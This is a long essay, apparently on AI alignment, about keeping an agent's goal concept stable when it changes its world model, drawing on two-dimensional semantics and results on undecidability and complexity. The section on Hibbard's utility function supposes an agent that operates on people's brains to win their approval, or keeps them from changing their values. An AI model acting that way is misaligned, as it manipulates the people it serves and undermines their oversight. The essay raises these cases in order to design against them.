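Chalmers and Jackson compare I to a "you are here" marker on a map. I consists of two statements, "I am A" and "now is B", where the rest of the description guarantees that exactly one individual fits A and exactly one time fits B. The procedure already places this marker on the designers at the moment they set the goal, so they can pick out the agent as "the system we are now switching on" and its operators as the people in charge of it. This works until someone copies the agent, after which the designers' descriptions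 may fit both copies equally well.

### Neutral descriptions

A base description can include the right facts and still be badly worded. Schwarz observes in *On the very idea of non-explicit analysis* that a verdict about a scenario seems to depend on how the scenario is presented. He gives two phrases that pick out the same scenario, "the actual scenario" and "the closest scenario to the actual one in which water is H2O". Someone who knew no chemistry could say what water is in that scenario if given the second phrase, but not if given the first.

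Chalmers proposes that a person considers a scenario by supposing that a canonical description of it is true. A canonical description of a centered world must be complete and, apart from the marker for its center, contain only semantically neutral terms. These terms apply in the same way whether one supposes a scenario is actual or imagines it as an alternative to the real world. He counts "and", "friend", "cause" and "consciousness" as neutral, but not "water", most names or most words for natural kinds. He also excludes words such as "heavy", whose application changes with the conversation.

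The requirement prevents circular reasoning. To describe a scenario using the word "water", a person would first have to decide what "water" applies to in it, but the judge needs the description to make that same decision. Using "carbon" would create the same problem for the diamond agent.

Chalmers considers a test on which a term is neutral if no exact duplicate of the speaker could use it to refer to something else. "Water" fails because a duplicate surrounded by a different liquid could use the word for that liquid. But an expression that simply names whatever height the speaker has passes the test, since duplicates have the same height, even though it isn't neutral. Chalmers leaves an exact definition of neutrality to future work and relies on an intuitive grasp of it for now. Designers would have to do the same, which seems manageable for a short list of base terms.

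The base description should leave out the goal term, but it can include facts about how people used that term. For a name like "Gödel", Chalmers allows a description to include facts about whom people called "Gödel", because a word in quotation marks is a different term from the word itself. By the same reasoning, a base description may include which stones people called "diamonds" when the designers set the goal.

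Schwarz also describes a way to construct an explicit definition of a concept, which bears on whether the designers need one. The method joins together every true conditional of the form "if D, then the extension of the concept is such-and-such", with one for each canonical description D, and replaces the concept's name with a variable. The resulting definition may be infinitely long, but he adds that a much shorter one would probably do if a rough fit is acceptable. For the designers, the long definition is the function E written out in full, and a program that learned E would be one of Schwarz's shorter versions.

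Schroeter (2004), in *The rationalist foundations of Chalmers's 2-d semantics*, doubts that such a language is available. She argues that Chalmers's approach needs a canonical language that gives people accurate access, by reasoning alone, to all the ways the world might be. Philosophers have long doubted that reasoning gives us such access, and she thinks the same doubts apply to whether a canonical vocabulary can exist and how we would recognize one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related possibility, that every way of thinking about the world rests on some further empirical assumption.

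Schroeter has a more specific worry about properties whose inner nature nobody can fully know. Perhaps we know quarks and gluons only through their effects. If so, two worlds could differ in what plays the gluon's role even though every description we could give would fit both. Chalmers replies that such hidden natures are controversial and may not make sense, and that his framework would still capture everything that is possible for all we can know. This worry hardly matters for the diamond agent, because a jeweller's verdict on whether a stone is a diamond doesn't depend on the inner nature of gluons.

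Recognition is a more serious problem for the designers. Their language only has to work for the models their agent will actually adopt, not for every possible world. But they have to choose it before they know what those models are, and a term can seem free of assumptions just because nobody has yet discovered the assumption behind it. Before the discovery of isotopes, "the same element" would have looked like a safe base term to chemists.

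### Signs of a bad base

Designers can look for two faults before they rely on a base.

One risk is that the base vocabulary contains the goal term under another name. Synonyms such as "adamantine" and "gem-grade carbon crystal" are easy to spot. Chalmers's ban on tricks such as encoding every truth in a single number also covers a base that lists propositions and marks each one as true. An agent could easily end up with something similar. If a program learns a base term called "feature 12" from examples that people labeled "diamond", then feature 12 is the goal term, and a judge who reads it only repeats the program's guess. A good check is to ask whether someone could fill in the description without first deciding what is diamond.

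The other fault is that a base can give the same description to two scenarios that deserve different verdicts. If only one of them contains diamond, no judge can get both right, because the verdict depends only on the description. A base of sensor readings gives the same description to the full vault and the screen in front of the webcam. The base used on the tray has this fault too if the designers would want to treat carbon-14 and ordinary carbon differently, since it describes them identically.

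Designers can search for these pairs by giving the judge extra facts about a scenario and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, they add a term for the fact that changed it. They can also remove any term whose absence never changes a verdict, which is a practical form of Chalmers's method of elimination. Both methods cover only scenarios that the designers can already describe. The atomic model did not include neutrons, so searching its states could not have shown that the base failed to distinguish two kinds of carbon.

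## Deciding what the goal term applies to in each scenario

Once the base vocabulary is in place, the judge can suppose that a described scenario is how things really are (the actual reading) or treat it as something that might have happened but didn't (the counterfactual reading). The two readings sometimes lead to opposite verdicts on whether the goal term applies.

English grammar marks the difference. "If the lakes hold XYZ, then water is XYZ" sounds right, and "If the lakes had held XYZ, they would not have held water" also sounds right to many philosophers. The first sentence is about what to conclude if XYZ turns up in our own lakes. The second is about a different world, but "water" still means the stuff we have in ours.

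### Water in four cases

Whether the liquid in the lakes is water depends on what our own lakes actually contain and on which scenario the judge is considering.

| Our own lakes really hold | Scenario with H2O in the lakes | Scenario with XYZ in the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | yes | no |
| XYZ | no | yes |

The actual reading uses only the cells where row and column match, because supposing that a scenario is real means supposing that our own lakes are as it describes. Both of those cells contain a yes. The counterfactual reading stays within one row. Ours is the top row, since chemists have found that our lakes contain H2O. The bottom row belongs to the people of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet like ours except that XYZ fills its lakes. The philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, in a passage that Chalmers and Jackson quote, suppose that these people would be correct to say that H2O,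 if there were any, wouldn't be water.

Chalmers gives a similar case with "Hesperus", a name for the evening star, which is in fact Venus. In his scenario, the bright object in the evening sky is a satellite of the earth, and Venus is visible only in the morning. If astronomers discovered that this was our situation, "Hesperus" would apply to the satellite. If we instead treat the scenario as a way things could have been, "Hesperus" still applies to Venus, so Hesperus cannot be seen in the evening there.

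The two readings agree for some words. "Philosopher" applies to beings with certain characteristic attributes on either reading, so designers whose goal term works like that don't have to choose between them. But "diamond" seems to work more like "water".

### What each reading does to an agent

An agent that has replaced its world model is like someone who has just learned what the lakes contain. The new model is its best account of the real world, so it would be odd for the agent to treat that model's states as counterfactual. AIXI-atomic did roughly this when it kept its old rule for counting diamond.

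The counterfactual reading is also hard to use. What "water" applies to in the counterfactual scenarios depends on what the lakes actually contain, which the designers can judge only by their current chemistry. In practice, choosing this reading means writing the current theory into the goal, so that water is H2O even if the lakes turn out to contain something else.

Take an agent whose goal is to supply as much water as possible. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the lakes hold H2O and a 10% chance that they hold XYZ. It can bottle 10 tonnes of lake liquid or make 12 tonnes of H2O in a factory. The expected scores, in tonnes, are:

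| Goal | Lake, before a test | Factory, before a test | Lake, after a test finds XYZ | Factory, after a test finds XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, on the actual reading | 10 | 10.8 | 10 | 0 |
| H2O, whatever turns up | 9 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

On the actual reading, the lake liquid is water either way, while the factory's output counts only if water is H2O, so the factory's expected value is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Both versions of the agent choose the factory before the test. Afterwards they make opposite choices, and the version with H2O written into its goal keeps filling tanks with a liquid that nobody has ever called water. Its designers could not have detected this difference from its choice between the two options before the discovery.

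Sometimes the designers do care about the theory. A firm that needs H2O for a chemical reaction has no use for XYZ, so it should make "H2O" its goal term, though the same question will then come up about "hydrogen" and "oxygen". Or suppose a space agency tells an agent to land a probe on Hesperus because it wants to study a planet. If the evening light turns out to be a satellite, under the actual reading the agent still sends the probe there, even though the agency no longer has its reason for going. The agency can fix this without changing what "Hesperus" applies to, by setting v, the function that puts a value on the extension, to zero for a satellite.

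The counterfactual reading is appropriate when the agent compares its own plans. Suppose the agent could drain the lakes and refill them with XYZ. If the lakes held H2O when the designers set the goal, the refilled lakes contain no water, as the top row of the table shows. The agent uses its evidence to determine which row it is in, and its plans then differ only by column. This division is a reconstruction, and it gives the same result as placing the marker on the designers at the moment they set the goal.

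Judges may not give the verdicts in the table. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report that people don't accept the standard Twin Earth verdict, which sorts things only by their deep causal properties. People use two sets of criteria for natural kinds. On a natural interpretation, one set concerns hidden structure and the other concerns surface features such as taste and appearance. If so, the liquid should count as water by both sets where row and column match, because there it has the familiar surface features and the structure that our own lakes turned out to have. The two sets conflict in the other two cells. This is a further reason to prefer the actual reading when the agent changes its model. It also means that the designers should ask the judge directly about substitutes, since an agent comparing plans will often have a cheap lookalike among its options.

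### Whose verdicts

The marker determines whose stones or lakes the goal term is about, but someone still has to read the descriptions and decide what the term applies to in each scenario. That could be the designers when they set the goal, the same designers after they have thought about it for longer, or people at some later time.

The simplest choice is to rely on what the designers think now, which nothing the agent does later can change. But designers may not know much about their own goal term. Chalmers and Jackson give the example of the astronomer Leverrier, who introduces "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus. His wife knows only that Neptune is something in the sky that her husband is looking for. Both can work out what the name applies to, but she needs information about his intentions to do so.

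A programmer who knows diamonds as "whatever the jewellers mean" is in her position. The base description for such a judge has to include facts about jewellers, but a gemmologist wouldn't need them. Even people who don't defer to anyone may have different concepts. In another of the paper's examples, a city-dweller uses "water" for what comes out of taps, a beach-dweller uses it for what is in the sea, and neither knows about the other source. If the two liquids turned out to differ, these judges could disagree without either making a mistake.

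The procedure needs considered verdicts, which the designers might reach by coming back to a case on another day or checking it against similar ones. But reflection has no obvious end point, and the agent may need an answer before the designers finish. If the agent predicts their considered verdict instead, it needs a way to tell reflection from persuasion, including its own attempts to persuade them.

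Asking the designers to explain their judgments may not help much either. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm surveyed psychological studies in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men gave reasons for having preferred it. So the reasons people give for a judgment can be poor evidence for it.

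People who judge a scenario at a later time will know more, but they may also use the goal's words differently. Doctors once used "rheumatism" for a group of symptoms that several diseases turned out to cause, and afterwards kept it for the symptoms. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that the word's earlier meaning may not have settled how doctors should use it later, and that they could just as rationally have kept it for the most common disease. An agent with the goal of curing rheumatism would then have ended up with different patients. They also point out that if people one day use "consciousness" or "life" for something else, this doesn't affect what we claim with those words today. Likewise, a goal that tracks the later usage of a word is a different goal from the one its designers set.

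### Hibbard's utility function

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives an exact formula in which people living at one time evaluate outcomes at another. In Hibbard's design, a system that takes no actions first learns a model of the world, including the people in it. It learns from records of people talking to many separate helper programs, each of which deals with only one person. A second agent then uses the learned model to decide how to act in the world.

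The second agent asks the modelled people to rate each possible future between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the people living in a future are the ones who rate it. Hibbard saw that this rewards the agent for altering people. Suppose a future in which the agent has cured a common disease gets 0.7 from the people in it, and a future in which it has operated on everyone's brain so that they approve of everything gets 1.0. The agent would then choose to operate because that future has the higher rating.

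He therefore takes the ratings from the people of the present. If they rate the cured future at 0.7 and the operated one at 0.05, the agent gains nothing from the surgery. The utility of a future history h′ of actions and observations becomes

U(h′) = Σ P(z′ | h′) × average over d of u(d, now, z′).

The sum runs over every history z′ of the model's internal states that fits h′, and P(z′ | h′) is the probability of z′ given h′. Each d is a person alive when the agent starts, and u(d, now, z′) is the rating that the modelled d, as they are now, gives to the situation at the end of z′. Hibbard's full function has three arguments: the history used to learn the model, the time from which the judges are taken, and the future being evaluated. He sets the second to the end of the learning period. In a later version, he adjusts the average so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising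 a high one.

To let a person in the present rate a future they haven't lived through, the agent runs two copies of its model side by side, one at the present and one at the end of the imagined future. It renders the future copy as video and audio, which the modelled person from the present explores freely before giving that future a numerical rating. Nobody has to understand how the model works inside, because the agent communicates with the modelled people in ordinary language, as it would with real ones.

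This partly solves the problem of choosing a judge, but it presents scenarios less well than a base description does. A person exploring pictures of a vault sees something sparkling, but would need to scratch or burn it to tell diamond from heavy glass, and the display covers only a short time. Hibbard acknowledges that picturing a future is less accurate than experiencing it.

He lets the judges change over time. He argues that people will choose to become richer and better educated, and that it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept running the world by our old values, just as it would be for us to live under the prejudices of past centuries. The agent therefore relearns people's values at regular intervals. These updates are built into the design, so the agent can't reject one for scoring badly by its current values. But if the agent could foresee the updates, it would have a reason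 to keep people from changing their minds.

The procedure can accommodate much of this argument by applying it only to v, so that later people could decide how much they want diamonds while the designers' verdicts still determine what counts as one. This works for diamonds but probably not for words like "person", where a change in what we value often shows up as a change in what the word covers.

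### The objection from background knowledge

So far the procedure has assumed that a competent speaker who reads a good enough description can reach a verdict by thinking. Block and Stalnaker argue that mastery of the word isn't enough, because our answers about imagined discoveries also depend on "implicit and explicit theories and general methodological principles" that we pick up from our scientific culture. Two people who know the same language could therefore have reason to answer differently if their experience and priorities differ.

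Block and Stalnaker point out that we use words like "water" on the assumption that they name a single natural kind. That assumption can fail in countless ways, and they doubt that knowing English tells anyone what to say in each case. They think people rely instead on principles such as simplicity and staying close to established usage. Chalmers and Jackson find some of these cases easy. If the lakes turned out to contain two different liquids in about equal amounts, we would say there are two sorts of water. If one liquid were dominant and the other occurred only in small pockets, we might count only the dominant one as water. They argue that such judgements may be as much a part of the concept of water as the verdict on Smith's belief about the Ford is part of the concept of knowledge.

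Their more general reply is to move the background into the description, as they do with the glass of H2O and the facts about what fills the lakes. Designers can do this with any fact they notice the judge using, but less easily with a principle for grouping things, such as "count lookalikes as one kind when they occur together". A description that includes a rule for applying "water" already contains part of the answer.

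Chalmers and Jackson argue for this remaining part as follows. Let B be a background belief, such as the belief that the world is fairly simple, and take a scenario whose description makes clear that B is false. Either B still influences the verdict in that scenario or it doesn't.

- If it does, B cannot be what justifies the verdict, because a reasonable judge who supposes that the scenario is real must also conclude that B is false. B has only shaped the concept that the judge now has.
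- If it doesn't, B matters only in scenarios whose descriptions already imply it. The judge could then work B out from the description, without having believed it beforehand.

The judge doesn't need B as an extra piece of evidence in either case. The argument seems sound if judges are ideally rational, and it is meant to show only that verdicts can be justified without relying on experience. But real judges can be careless. A chemist may read that B is false in the scenario and keep answering out of habit as though it were true. For designers, a verdict from such a habit is just as bad as one from faulty evidence.

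### Elpidorou's dilemma

In *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, Elpidorou attacks a narrower claim, the Conceptual Competence Principle. It holds that someone competent with an everyday concept can determine, by reasoning alone, what the concept applies to in any world, given a complete microphysical description of that world. He argues that Chalmers and Jackson need this principle and can't defend it.

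They need the principle to get from "H2O covers 60% of the earth" to "water covers 60% of the earth", because the reasoner must first establish from facts about particles that H2O is the familiar clear liquid. Their argument stops there unless they accept the principle, in which case they can either appeal to what speakers are able to do or claim that the ability is part of having the concept.

Ordinary speakers can recognise water from a description of a clear, drinkable liquid that runs in rivers, but not from the positions of its molecules. Nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept. If the ability to recognise water from molecular positions belongs to the concept itself, the reasoner must have principles that connect particles with everyday things. Including these principles in the concept or in the microphysical description would assume what needs to be proved.

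Elpidorou thinks the reasoner could not deduce the connections instead. To find an object's mass by adding up the masses of its particles, one must already know which particles make up the object. He compares this to a picture on a screen. The pixels determine what the picture shows, but someone with only a list of pixels needs more information to tell what that is.

Both parts have replies. The principle concerns an ideal reasoner, so the failures of ordinary speakers don't refute it. Chalmers and Jackson also include facts about conscious experience in their base, and a reasoner might use these to find which arrangements of particles look like a clear liquid to the people nearby. Whether this would be enough is still in dispute.

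The designers can leave that dispute open. Elpidorou himself finds it reasonable that a person can work out what a concept applies to when the description uses familiar terms at the same level as the concept. The table of three solids and the scratch test both use such terms. His charge of triviality doesn't affect the designers either, since they aren't trying to prove that truths about diamonds follow from physics by reason alone. If they know that a certain arrangement of nuclei and electrons will scratch sapphire, they can include that fact in the description map.

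His argument does count against using microphysics as the base vocabulary, because the judge would then be given the descriptions that speakers can't use. With a familiar base, the description map has to supply the missing connections, and for a new physics, perhaps nobody knows them yet.

Elpidorou reports that Joseph Levine rejects even the version with familiar terms, and that Andrew Melnyk thinks someone can have a concept without being able to say what it applies to under every description of how the world might be. Melnyk adds that someone may be disposed to apply a word in a certain way without knowing how they would have applied it if the world had turned out differently. If he is right, the designers should put less trust in a verdict on a remote scenario if they collect it in advance, and ask the judge again if the scenario turns out to be real.

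### Verdicts that depend on the old theory

The dispute over justification leaves designers with a practical problem. If a verdict depends on a mistaken belief from the old theory, recording the verdict will carry the mistake into the new model.

Suppose the judge is a chemist who was taught that all atoms of an element weigh the same, as chemists believed before they discovered isotopes. The designers describe a stone that looks like a diamond, scratches sapphire and has four bonds per atom, but mention that about one atom in ninety is a twelfth heavier than the rest. The chemist concludes that the heavier atoms belong to another element and don't count as diamond, and the designers record that verdict.

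The heavier atoms are carbon-13, which makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon. When the agent adopts a nuclear model, it will count an atom only if that atom and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, so it will leave out every carbon-13 atom and every atom bonded to one. The probability that an atom counts is about 0.989^5, or 0.946. The agent would therefore score a 3 g diamond at about 2.8 g, and it might spend effort removing carbon-13 from good stones.

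The designers can look for such verdicts by giving the same description to judges with different backgrounds. This test is a reconstruction, adapted from the argument about B. The designers pick a belief that the old theory implies, write a scenario where it is false, and put the scenario to people who hold the belief and people who don't. For the stone, one judge could be a jeweller who has never studied chemistry. The designers then tell the believers explicitly that the belief is false in this scenario, and ask again.

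| Result | Likely explanation | What the designers do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same verdict throughout | The belief makes no difference here | Keep the verdict |
| The believers change their verdict when told | They were relying on the old theory | Record the new verdict and recheck similar cases |
| The groups agree only after both learn some further fact | The description left out something relevant | Add a term for that fact to the base vocabulary |
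| The groups still disagree when everyone knows all the facts | They have different concepts | Decide whose concept the goal uses |

If the chemist learns that atoms of one element can differ in weight and then says "in that case it's all diamond", the earlier verdict came from the chemist's old theory. If the chemist still excludes the heavy atoms, weight is part of what the chemist means by "diamond", and the designers have to decide whether it is part of what they mean.

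The test works only for beliefs that someone thinks to vary. Judges with very different training are useful because they disagree about cases the designers wouldn't have thought to check. For example, the jeweller would have raised the problem with the chemist's verdict without knowing what an isotope is.

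## The cost of complete descriptions

The chemist who judged the carbon-13 stone read a few sentences about it. PQTI, the four-part base that Chalmers and Jackson propose, would give the chemist a description of the whole world, down to the last particle. That length doesn't matter in an argument about what follows from what, but an agent has to store the description, and someone has to reach a verdict on it before the agent acts. Writing one full description, working out the verdict from it, and covering every scenario would each take resources.

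A complete description of even a small stone is very long. A gram of diamond, which as a cube would be less than 7 mm across, has about 5 × 10^22 atoms. Giving one atom's position to the nearest picometre (a trillionth of a metre) takes about 100 binary digits, so the positions of all the atoms would fill some 30 billion hard drives of 20 terabytes each, without counting the electrons. The description of a perfect crystal could be compressed to a line or two because its atoms repeat one pattern, but a complete description of a real stone must also include its defects and the vibrations of its atoms.

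Judging the stone's atoms at one per second would then take a person about 1.6 × 10^15 years, over 100,000 times the age of the universe. A computer would be far quicker, since each atom can be judged from its neighbours alone and the work grows in proportion to the size of the stone. For other questions, the work grows much faster. Whether the stone scratches sapphire depends on the collective behaviour of many electrons, and an exact quantum description of just 300 particles with two states each generally takes 2^300 numbers.

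The size of the base also limits what share of scenarios anyone can cover. A base with 300 yes-or-no facts allows 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, which is roughly twenty billion for every atom in the observable universe. Many combinations are impossible, but even if only one in a billion were possible, about 2 × 10^81 would remain.

Reducing one of these costs can leave the others unchanged or raise them. A description that gives only the laws of physics and a starting state is short, but the judge may then have to simulate everything that follows. Judging only a sample of cases reduces the number of scenarios to cover, but does not make each description shorter.

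### Reasoning without a limit

Chalmers avoids these difficulties by idealising the reasoner. On his account a thought is a priori if some possible course of thinking, however long, would justify it without observation. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but his account has no scenario in which it is false. In a footnote he considers the possibility that no mind could ever think for more than 10^100 steps. A mathematical truth that needed a longer proof would then not count as a priori.

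He also idealises descriptions by allowing infinitely long sentences, which a complete specification of a scenario can require. He finds it plausible that a countably infinite list of finite sentences, joined by "and", could specify the actual world, because current physics seems to need only continuous functions on fairly well-behaved spaces. In an infinite world, the "that's all" clause would usually be infinitely long as well, though he thinks a finite sentence might serve the same purpose.

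Chalmers says that this framework best suits reasoners who may lack empirical knowledge but can do any amount of a priori reasoning. Bounded agents can't use it, because they have doubts that an ideal reasoner doesn't. Suppose a furnace will burn 1 g of diamond unless a certain computer program stops within 10^30 steps. The agent has the program's full code but not enough time to run it. It should probably give each outcome some probability, say a half, and score the situation at 0.5 g. But the code determines what happens, so only one of the outcomes is a genuine scenario. If every base description has to describe a genuine scenario, the agent has no description to which it can assign the other half of its probability.

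Limited judges also accept descriptions that an ideal reasoner would reject. For example, no molecule can have 101 atoms each bonded to exactly three others, because every bond has two ends and 101 × 3 = 303 is odd, but a limited judge could easily miss this. One such mistake does little damage. The risk is greater for an agent that compares thousands of plans, because the plan with the highest score is often one where a mistake has raised the score.

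### Scenarios for limited reasoners

To define a space of scenarios for reasoners who sometimes miss things, Chalmers suggests that a statement might count as possible unless a limited sort of reasoning, such as a proof of at most n steps, can refute it. He expects a spectrum of such spaces, from the ideal one to one in which anything is possible, rather than a single correct limit.

Jago (2009), in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, starts with "open worlds", an idea from the philosopher Graham Priest. In an open world, every sentence can be true or false independently of every other, so "A and B" may be true while "B and A" is false. If all open worlds counted as scenarios, nothing would be impossible, so Jago keeps only those that are not obviously impossible. He bases this standard on what we expect of a sincere and rational person who isn't a perfect logician. We expect such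 a person to reject round squares, but not to spot every consequence of a long theory. Whether something is obvious often has no definite answer, so Jago accepts that his space of scenarios has fuzzy boundaries.

Bjerring argues in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* (2010) that a space between perfect logic and "anything goes" is "hard, if not impossible" to construct. Chalmers credits him with finding problems in two natural constructions. The first requires only that limited reasoning can't refute any single sentence in a scenario, so a scenario can combine sentences in almost any way. The second requires that limited reasoning can't refute any combination of a scenario's sentences. This excludes sentences that only a very long proof could refute from every scenario, although the limited reasoner can't rule them out.

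An example with 100 stones shows why the middle ground is so narrow. Suppose each stone is heavier than the next, from stone 1 to stone 100, and stone 100 is heavier than stone 1. Someone who combines two comparisons at a time needs 98 steps to find the contradiction, so a limited reasoner might miss it. But a maximally specific scenario also has to include whether stone 1 is heavier than each of the other stones. The answer is yes for stone 2 and no for stone 100, so it must change somewhere in between. If it changes between stones 56 and 57, then stone 1 is heavier than stone 56, stone 56 is heavier than stone 57, and stone 1 is not heavier than stone 57, which is obviously impossible. The contradiction can stay hidden only if the scenario leaves some comparisons out.

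Bjerring's thesis presents a dilemma for such models, in one part of which he claims that all inconsistent scenarios are trivially impossible. His later paper *Problems in Epistemic Space* applies this criticism to Jago's model, which ranks scenarios by how far we would expect people to reject them. He concludes that to model ordinary reasoners we must give up the principle that every gain in information eliminates scenarios and every elimination of scenarios is a gain in information.

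The designers don't need a perfect space, because their base descriptions would not be maximally specific anyway. A practical agent could assign ordinary probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't finished, and the designers could set a time limit for the judge. Some of the agent's beliefs might then contradict each other without its noticing. The designers would also have to record "no verdict yet" separately from "unsettled", since more computing time could resolve the first but not the second. These rules are a reconstruction, and neither Jago nor Bjerring proposes them.

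### Properties that no algorithm can compute in general

More computing time doesn't always help either. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Physicists have built mathematical models of materials whose large-scale properties depend on whether a particular program stops.

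Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, use the Ising lattice, a simple model of a magnet. Each point of a square grid has a spin of 0 or 1 and interacts only with its four neighbours. Their result assumes that:

- the lattice is infinite;
- the same block of interactions repeats throughout it;
- an external magnetic field fixes the spins along one edge;
- the lattice is in its lowest-energy state.

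Each block is designed so that its lowest-energy arrangement carries out a logical operation, with the input on one side and the output on the opposite side. Successive layers then work like successive steps of a computation that starts from the fixed edge. Added "magnifier" blocks become all 0s or all 1s depending on the value that passes through them, so the magnetisation (the proportion of spins in state 1) depends on the result of the computation. No algorithm can calculate the magnetisation for every such lattice, and the same holds for several measures of how far spins are correlated. Many individual lattices are still easy to solve.

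Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) prove a similar result for quantum systems in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*. The spectral gap is the difference between a system's two lowest energies. Their particles form a square grid whose size goes to infinity. Each particle has the same finite number of possible states, and only neighbours interact, always in the same way. Even if the system is guaranteed to have either a gap of at least 1 or a continuous range of energies directly above the lowest, no algorithm can always tell which.

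In some of these models, a sample looks gapless as it grows, until a gap of 1 suddenly appears at a certain size. That size can be arbitrarily large and no algorithm can compute it, so extrapolating from small samples fails in general. Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial" and did not know whether the result survives small changes to them or holds in one dimension. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) have since proved undecidability for one-dimensional chains in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, using a definition of the gap that doesn't depend on what happens at the ends.

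These results are compatible with a complete base description settling the large-scale facts. Gu and colleagues start from the interactions and the fixed edge, without a list of all the spins. Anyone who had that infinite list and could do infinitely many steps of reasoning could find the magnetisation by averaging. Chalmers and Jackson's base includes such particular facts along with the laws. The problem arises for an agent that knows the laws and has to predict the state its actions will lead to.

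The kind of goal matters too. Someone can count diamond atom by atom, but a goal of making a strong magnet or a material with a spectral gap concerns the kind of property these constructions exploit.

### Finite systems

A real tray is finite, and Gu and colleagues grant that most scientists would regard the behaviour of any finite system with finite energy as computable. They reply that physicists understand large samples through concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. The concession seems more important than the reply for an agent, which doesn't need an elegant theory of all trays to get an answer about this one.

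But even a computable answer may take too long to compute. In *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems*, Devulapalli, Mooney and Watson (2025) study the problem of deciding whether a simple property of a finite chain of quantum particles, averaged over a long time, settles near a given value. The chain starts in a simple state, and all neighbours interact in the same way. When each particle has at least 51 states, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Researchers generally don't expect an efficient algorithm for such problems, even on a quantum computer.

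Matsumoto (2025), in *More on Intractability of Thermalization*, finds that a related problem on finite lattices is either PSPACE-complete or EXPSPACE-complete, depending on how the input size is defined. EXPSPACE allows exponentially more memory than PSPACE. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects Gu and colleagues' undecidable properties with known NP-complete problems on finite lattices, whose solutions are easy to check but probably hard to find. All these results concern the worst case, so they rule out a method that is efficient for every system, but there could still be a good method for stones. De Blanc admits that his own method of translating between models is also intractable.

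### Coarse descriptions that still fix the goal

The most obvious way to simplify a complete description is to leave out facts that make no difference to the goal. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) makes this idea precise. A coarse description divides the detailed states of a system into blocks and treats all the states in a block alike. Given a quantity to predict and a number of time steps, two states belong in the same block exactly when they give the same values of that quantity throughout the period. This is the coarsest division that keeps all the information the prediction needs.

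The procedure can use the judge's score as the quantity, which is a reconstruction. Take four possible trays:

| Tray | Diamond now | Diamond tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 g of diamond at room temperature | 3 g | 3 g |
| 3 g of diamond in a lit furnace with plenty of air | 3 g | 0 g |
| 3 g of graphite at room temperature | 0 g | 0 g |
| 3 g of graphite in the same furnace | 0 g | 0 g |

If only the present matters, two blocks are enough, and the description can leave out the temperature. If tomorrow also matters, the first two trays need separate blocks, but the two graphite trays can still share one. Grouping cases this way greatly reduces their number when few facts matter. If the verdict depends on only 10 of the 300 yes-or-no facts, the judge has 1,024 cases to consider.

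This shortcut can merge states that later turn out to differ. Suppose the agent acquires a press that turns hot graphite into diamond. The two graphite trays now lead to different amounts of diamond tomorrow, but a description without temperature can't tell them apart. Palessandro separates two questions about such changes. The first is whether people can list in advance a vocabulary rich enough for every description the task may require, and the second is whether they can tell which terms on the list will ever become relevant.

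For a finite, deterministic system with known rules, an exhaustive search can in principle answer both, because there are finitely many ways to divide the states into blocks and every sequence of states eventually repeats. But the number of possible divisions grows quickly, from 115,975 for ten states to about 5 × 10^13 for twenty. For an infinite system, Palessandro constructs a case with a complete list of terms where no algorithm can decide for every term whether the system will ever need it, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

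When designers can limit how much the merged states differ, they can also limit the damage. Suppose the coarse score of every plan is within 0.1 g of its true score. The true score of the plan with the highest coarse score is then at most 0.2 g below that of the best plan, since the coarse score may be 0.1 g too high for the chosen plan and 0.1 g too low for the best one. This guarantee holds only if the 0.1 g limit applies to every plan, including strange ones that nobody checked.

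### Describing only the relevant region

The designers can also describe the tray and leave out the rest of the universe. The description must still include the facts about the jewellers' stones at the moment the designers set the goal, but these are the same for every plan, so the designers need to write them down only once.

Light travels about 1.1 billion kilometres in an hour, so a description certain to include everything that could affect the tray within an hour would have to extend past Jupiter. In practice the designers would describe the room and perhaps the building, and accept some error because something outside, such as a fire next door, might affect the tray.

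Xu and colleagues show how hard it can be to know how far out to search. Their method examines a finite stretch of an infinite chain and gives an upper limit on the gap of the whole chain. Longer stretches give tighter limits that approach the true value, but no general method can determine in advance how long a stretch is needed for a given accuracy. They prove a similar result about whether a given simple state is one of the chain's lowest-energy states. If it isn't, a long enough finite check will show this, but no finite check can confirm that it is. Likewise, searching a limited region can show that the smallpox goal has failed but never that it has succeeded.

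### Models with several levels

Yudkowsky's realistic agent, which thinks about wings for one task and atoms for another, needs a map of the world with several levels. When Yudkowsky wrote his Arbital page, nobody had proposed a way to formalize probability theory with such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. He suggested trying just two levels, perhaps with half adders, small circuits that add two binary digits.

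At the upper level, a half adder is a thing that adds. At the lower level it consists of two gates. One, an XOR gate, gives the last digit of the sum, and the other, an AND gate, gives the carried digit. Suppose that the AND gate is broken and always gives 0:

| Inputs | Upper level predicts | Broken circuit gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 01 | 01 |
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 00 |

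The levels' predictions differ only when both inputs are 1. An agent that gives the gate a 1% chance of being broken in this way should then expect "10" with probability 0.99, and can ignore the gates for all other inputs. For the tray, the agent could similarly treat each solid as a single object and look at atoms only where they might change the verdict.

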